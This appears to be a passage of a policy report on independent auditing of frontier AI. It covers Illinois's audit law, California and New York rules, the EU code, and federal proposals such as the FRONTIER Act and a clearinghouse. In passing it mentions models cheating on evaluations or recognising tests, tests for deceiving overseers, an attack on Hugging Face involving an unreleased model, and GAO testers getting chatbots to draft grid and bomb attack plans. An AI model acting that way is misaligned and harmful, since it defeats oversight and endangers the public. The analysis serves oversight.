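- The regulator knows that a test has taken place. A large drug trial involves hospitals, ethics boards and outside doctors, while a developer can test a model without telling anyone.
- Somebody would notice unapproved sales. Doctors, pharmacists and insurers all help to police drugs, but no similar network exists for AI.

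A model trained in a country with lax rules could also cause harm elsewhere, so one strict regulator might achieve little.

Defining the product to be regulated is hard. Some laws, for example, use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Epoch estimates that xAI used about five times the threshold to train Grok 4, and that OpenAI used about two-thirds of it to train GPT-5, which scored slightly higher on the index. Both estimates are speculative and the two scores are close. But if the estimates are roughly right, the threshold would have covered Grok 4 and excluded GPT-5, which was at least as capable. The AI Now Institute discusses alternatives, such as covering any product that a company sells or setting separate duties for each firm in the supply chain.

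Carpenter and Ezell partly answer their own objections. Frontier training takes so much computing power that cloud companies and regulators could probably detect it, and its cost may limit the industry to a few large firms, which are easier to supervise. Strict rules in one place also do not always drive business to places with laxer rules. European drug regulators once accepted weaker evidence than the FDA, but they moved towards the American standard.

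Carpenter and Ezell mainly suggest learning from lighter rules first. Developers could register models and report incidents, regulators could find out which measurements predict trouble, and an approval system could follow if the evidence supported one. American drug law grew in a similar way, but it took most of a century, and Carpenter and Ezell admit that gradual learning works badly if the worst harm comes early and is irreversible.

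Other critics would object to requiring approval even if the tests were good. Lyons (2026) argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that compulsory vetting would add little security and would damage innovation and competition. The Cato Institute (2026) fears that an agency with a veto would punish companies the government dislikes. The administration's treatment of Anthropic makes this concern hard to dismiss. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told Lawfare that the executive branch has no clear legal authority to require vetting before release, so Congress would probably have to act.

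The AI Now Institute is more sympathetic to strong regulation but worries that the industry would capture the regulator. It points out that Scott Gottlieb joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation as head of the FDA. An AI agency would find it harder to avoid such ties, because it would have to recruit from a much smaller group of companies.

These objections apply mainly to giving a regulator a veto that depends on today's tests, and much less to letting independent experts examine the models. Just as a bank examiner doesn't approve each loan, an AI evaluator with secure access could report her findings without deciding whether the model goes on sale.

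### What legislators can order and what they can't

Legislators could require outside testing, set a minimum time for it, protect confidential information and pay for staff and computers. None of this has to wait for a better science of evaluation. But they cannot order a test that predicts real harm, or one that no model will recognise as a test, because designing such tests needs more research. Some of that research needs records and models that only the developers have, so researchers may need access to them before they can design the tests.

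Writing a particular test into law too early would be risky. German banks learned to produce the numbers that their capital rules rewarded, and American officials sometimes mistook good laboratory records for good science. Legislators who set a pass mark on METR's time horizon would have had to decide in advance how to count cheating, and that decision alone might have determined whether GPT-5.6 Sol passed.

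## Laws and proposals to build independent capacity for AI

An outside audit is one of the easier things for legislators to demand, and Illinois has already required one. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. California and New York had already passed safety laws for large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to make developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Congress had enacted none of the federal bills described below by early December 2026.

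### The audit that Illinois requires

The audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Each developer must publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits the risk of a catastrophe. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's framework requirements. Audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

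The company hires and pays the auditor, who must have suitable experience. The auditor can see all the necessary material but must follow the company's security and confidentiality rules, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Carahsoft, a technology supplier, writes in its summary of the law that the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted report, and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

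Suppose Merrow, the fictional developer, promises in its framework to call in outside testers whenever a model completes more than 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks. Its new model completes 55 percent, so Merrow doesn't call them in. The auditor can confirm the score and report that Merrow kept its promise, but a compliance audit may not reveal whether 40 percent would have been a more sensible limit. Good laboratory practice rules have the same weakness.

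Merrow can't leave awkward subjects out of its framework, though. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the subjects the framework must cover, including cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the risks of models that a company uses only internally. Auditing internal models is valuable because an unreleased model did most of the damage in the attack on Hugging Face. Large developers must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. An auditor could also catch a company that had skipped its own tests without saying so, which outsiders can rarely do now.

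The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, while the EU can fine a developer 3 percent. A public report that a company broke its own safety rules might cost it more than the penalty. The leading model will change about seven times between annual audits if it keeps changing every seven weeks, so these audits can assess a company's habits better than they can assess any one model.

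### California and New York

By contrast, California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, sets standards for auditors but does not require any developer to hire one. By 1 January 2028 a state agency must write criteria for designating private auditors as independent verification organisations, according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants must show that they have enough technical experts and can manage conflicts of interest, and they will propose their own tests and measurements. Auditors may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, provided it doesn't depend on the result.

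SB 813 requires the designated auditors to report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on funding changes that affect their independence, but it does not require them to hand over their audits. Developers' one legal incentive to volunteer for an audit is that a court can consider it if someone sues over harm from their AI. The audit must have followed the state's standards, and it does not settle the case. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law appropriates no money for any of this.

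Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. CIO Dive reports that it creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Developers and the public will be able to see who offers audits, but nobody has to use the registry to buy one. Virginia has asked officials to study whether a system of verification organisations would work there.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the act follows the same template as California's main safety law of 2025. The act does not require audits. The state is setting up an AI office inside its Department of Financial Services, which also examines banks. The office will receive what developers choose to write about themselves, without an outside auditor's report to compare it with.

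### Outside evaluation under the EU's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Most of the leading American developers signed at least the chapter on safety and security, but Meta refused.

The safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing a "systemic risk". Signatories promise that both their own staff and qualified independent evaluators will test these models. The developer finds the evaluators and normally pays them. The evaluators need expertise in the danger they are testing for and must protect confidential information. The developer reports the results to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary.

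A developer can skip the outside test if its new model is about as safe as one that has already passed. It can also skip the test if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second exemption is realistic because the field has only a few dozen organisations, but it gives developers that want to avoid outsiders a reason to search half-heartedly. The AI Office will have to decide how thorough the search must be.

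### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the non-binding White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They agreed, among other things, that internal and external auditors would assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). No law stops a signatory from choosing a friendly auditor, keeping the report private or abandoning the audits.

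OpenAI announced its embedded assessments seven weeks after the Accord and counted them towards its commitments, whereas the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. The government's other voluntary scheme, the testing of models under Executive Order 14409, is less transparent. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the administration nor a developer has to publish the results or even disclose that a review took place.

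### Six proposals compared

Most proposals in Washington copy an existing institution in finance, nuclear power or defence. They differ mainly in who would employ the experts and who would choose them.

| Proposal | Who employs the experts | What they see and how they judge it | Who pays and who chooses | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulatory body like FINRA | A private body that developers join | Models and records, judged by the body's own standards | Developers pay; the body chooses | Orders to fix faults, possible loss of certification |
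| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Unredacted material; is the risk of catastrophe acceptably low? | The developer does both | Penalties; the commerce secretary can suspend development in an emergency |
| Clearinghouse | Accredited private auditors | Audits that meet common minimum standards | Developers pay into a pool; the clearinghouse assigns | An audit report, with no power over a release |
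| Research centres as assessors | Federally funded research centres | The government's own standards for testing models | The government does both | Advice to the agencies, which decide |
| More money for CAISSI | The Commerce Department | Whatever developers agree to show; CAISSI's own tests | The government does both | Nothing binding |
| Federal examiners inside developers | The federal government | All models and facilities, judged by official hazard levels | The government chooses; the source of money is unsettled | Penalties for hiding risks, with no stated power to block a release |

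### A private regulator like FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, is a private body that writes rules for more than 3,000 American securities brokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. The brokers fund it, and the SEC supervises it. AI companies and legislators have taken up the idea of a similar body for AI, according to an essay from the Cato Institute. Its technical experts could update tests for AI models nearly as fast as the models change, and a federal agency would make the final decision on whether to block a model.

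Cato doubts that the division of labour would last. In 1934 Congress let stock exchanges largely govern themselves, with the SEC able to step in if needed. The exchanges' failings led Congress to give the SEC much more power over their rules and discipline in 1975. More recently, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a broker before the SEC had reviewed the case. A private body that could keep a frontier model off the market would have even more power, so courts would expect close government supervision. That supervision would bring back the appeals and delays that supporters of self-regulation hope to avoid.

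Cato would instead have several private bodies, each under an agency that already deals with the danger that body covers. A body for hacking risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, for example, and one for biological risks to the health department. CAISSI would decide which models the system covers and set a minimum standard for all the bodies. Only the government could impose penalties or block a model.

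This makes sense where an agency knows things that developers don't, as the Energy Department does about nuclear weapons. It's harder to say which agency should supervise tests for whether a model deceives the people overseeing it, because no agency has long experience with such tests. Several bodies would also compete for the same few experts. Cato recognises that developers might look for the most lenient body, and relies on the federal minimum to limit the damage.

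An AI version of FINRA would have another weakness, which Cato does not discuss, because it would depend much more on each member for funding. If five developers shared the costs equally, each would supply 20% of the budget, while the average FINRA member supplies about 0.03%.

### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is closer to the American system for auditing company accounts. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It grew out of a draft they had published in June as the Great American AI Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A new under secretary of commerce would license and oversee independent verification organisations, much as the PCAOB oversees accounting firms. Each very large developer would have to hire one of these organisations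 for continuing assessment, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026).

These verifiers would do more than the auditors in Illinois. They would judge whether a developer's framework, management and safeguards reduce the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level. A verifier could therefore tell Merrow that its 60 percent limit was too high, which is more useful to know than whether Merrow respected the limit. But the judgement would rely on tests that cannot yet predict real harm, and two honest verifiers might disagree about it, which would give Merrow a reason to hire the more lenient one.

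Licensing should help, because verifiers would risk losing their licences as well as their clients. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, says that Congress's audit office, the GAO, would also have to report every year on whether verifiers were staying independent of the industry. The PCAOB's record is somewhat encouraging, since its inspectors now find far fewer deficient audits at the largest firms, even though companies still choose their auditors. But those inspectors can compare an auditor's work with detailed professional standards, and AI verifiers don't yet have standards that are as settled.

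Based on the findings, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The government could also seek civil or criminal penalties against a company that did not comply.

The bill's effect on state laws is disputed. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including outside audits, so it might override the Illinois requirement before anyone has carried out an audit under it. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws that give more protection, but no bill text has followed. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois officials can accept compliance with federal audit rules that are at least as strict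 as the state's.

### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would still choose their own examiners. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, instead proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each company. Auditors in the Gujarat pollution trial reported much more honestly under a similar arrangement, though the researchers also changed several other things.

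Suppose three accredited firms could audit Merrow. Two of them accept a written account of how Merrow trained its model, and the third always asks for the original records. If Merrow can choose its auditor, it won't hire the strict firm until that firm becomes less strict. If the clearinghouse assigns the firms in rotation instead, the strict firm gets a third of the audits even if it keeps asking for the records.

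The fees are the plan's weak point, because the Federation would let developers opt in. A developer that disliked its auditor could stop paying and hire another. Congress could fix this by making the fee compulsory, as it did for the companies that fund the PCAOB.

Garcia and Siegel Singh favour private auditors partly because they expect federal agencies to become less expert and more partisan. They blame recent Supreme Court decisions, including one on the president's power to dismiss members of independent agencies. But their clearinghouse would also be federal, and a White House that can stop CAISSI from publishing might pressure the officials who assign auditors. Assigning auditors at random, by a published method, would make such pressure harder to hide.

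### Research centres and more money for CAISSI

The Federation of American Scientists separately proposes that federally funded research centres assess the National Security Agency's standards for testing models. The centres' engineers have security clearances and a steady income from the government, and few private evaluators have either. But the centres would mainly be checking the government's test, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's laboratories can also repeat a company's own accident calculation. A research centre could do something similar for AI only if it had the model.

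H.R. 9363 would give CAISSI more money, which it could use to hire more testers and buy more computing time, but developers could still refuse to let it test their models. Unless the administration lets CAISSI publish its assessments again, the extra money would help the White House understand AI but do little to inform Congress, the states or the public.

### Federal examiners inside the developers

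*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal, would place a team of federal examiners inside each company that develops the most advanced models. It borrows from bank and nuclear supervision, and from the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in weapons factories to watch production. The examiners would have full access to models and facilities during development. They would deal only with national security and stay out of business decisions and disputes over what chatbots may say.

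They would also have a scale to measure against. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories and several security and health agencies would sort models into hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would require specific safeguards, as biosafety levels do for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

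The agencies would have six months to publish the levels, which is optimistic given that AISI needed five months to build a single simulated network. Levels may also be harder to assign to models than to viruses. Scientists can study how a virus spreads before choosing its safety level, but a model's abilities may change when somebody connects it to new tools. The proposal does not specify who would pay the examiners or mention a power to stop a release. Without that power, even correct warnings may achieve little, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank when nobody acted on the examiners' warnings.

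Other politicians and companies have proposed parts of the same plan:

- Senators negotiating a bipartisan bill in September discussed letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).
- Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants testing by both government and independent experts, and audits before a model's release (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes her plan).
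- Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an outline for legislation on 30 November. It includes evaluators with "employee-like access" and a government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

Two bills would make developers submit their models to a government tester instead. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would give the National Security Agency 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine whether a model has dangerous hacking abilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, MeriTalk reports. The deadline protects companies from indefinite delay, but an agency with too few testers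 would approve models by default.

In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and require developers to supply code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. No outside evaluator has such access today.

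### Private auditors or public examiners

One argument for relying mainly on private auditors is that private firms can pay staff more than the government can and change their tests without a formal rulemaking. Several firms using different methods may also notice different things. Private auditors also don't work for the president, which looks more important after what happened to CAISSI in 2026. AP reports that AVERI, which develops auditing standards, supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers.

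Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would start with government examiners. Its blueprint (ARI, 2026) would let accredited private verifiers help them only once the market for verifiers was robust enough to resist capture by the industry. That could take a long time, because an AI auditor has perhaps half a dozen possible clients and would find it hard to risk offending one, while an accounting firm has thousands. Gottheimer says outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews.

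Public investigators can also test products without asking for permission. In November, the GAO reported that its staff, posing as would-be attackers, had got four leading chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, to draw up usable plans for attacking the power grid and setting off a bomb, each in less than 12 hours (Kornbluh, 2026, *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*). But the GAO is an audit office with no special access to AI companies, and this kind of test cannot cover models that a company has not released.

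Research on auditors does not favour public employees as such. The auditors in Gujarat worked for private firms throughout the trial, and became more honest after the researchers began to assign and pay them. Public examiners have also failed, including at Davis-Besse, where the regulator gave way to the company. Assigning private auditors centrally deals with the pressure they will feel from a company that picks them. Public examiners will feel pressure from politicians, and a legal duty to publish findings would help with that.

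In September, ARI and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders about a federal law. In the letter, which ARI published, they asked for mandatory independent audits and government-set safety standards. They did not specify whether the auditors should be public or private.

### Whether there are enough auditors

Any of these laws could fail for lack of people. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, commented that the audits and risk evaluations in one federal plan depend on methods and a supply of certified assessors that do not yet exist. Building them would take years, and the think tank worries most about doing things in the wrong order. The state laws already show the difficulty, since California has until 1 January 2028 to decide who counts as a qualified verifier, and the Illinois audits begin that day.

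Suppose Congress placed 20 examiners at each of six developers, and 40 of the 120 needed doctorates in AI. Only nine new AI doctoral graduates from American and Canadian universities took government jobs in 2024. At that rate, recruiting 40 would take more than four years. The government could instead hire experienced people from the developers, but then many examiners would be judging former colleagues.

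Paying the federal team of 120 would be easier. At $300,000 each for salary and overheads, they would cost $36 million a year, excluding computing. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year, which is more than five times the cost of the federal team.

The shortage of auditors is a good reason to introduce an audit requirement gradually, but not to wait until enough auditors exist. Few people will train for the work while developers can decline to buy it. In the drug industry, legal duties helped to create the contract laboratories. Illinois gave about 18 months' notice of its audits and required them only from the largest companies. A legislature could add grants for training and a rule that auditors must say when they have no validated test. Without such measures, the first audits may come from large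 consulting firms with many staff but little experience with frontier models.

### What could pass in 2027

Bills that Congress has not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill usually needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so if every Democrat supported an AI audit law, it would need four Republican votes, which looks possible.

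The larger obstacle is Trump, who said in September that existing powers were enough. Overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. It suggests adding AI measures to bills that have to pass. More money for CAISSI would fit easily into a spending bill, but a new licensing system for auditors would be harder to add.

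Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. He will need to define its scope carefully, because his earlier AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face that helped inspire it. That bill would let the Homeland Security Department order a company to shut down a dangerous system, but it covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured tests. The attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

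States may act sooner than Congress. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and any of those states could copy the Illinois audit requirement. If several did, developers would have to commission multiple audits a year from the same small group of auditors, unless the states agreed to accept one another's audits.
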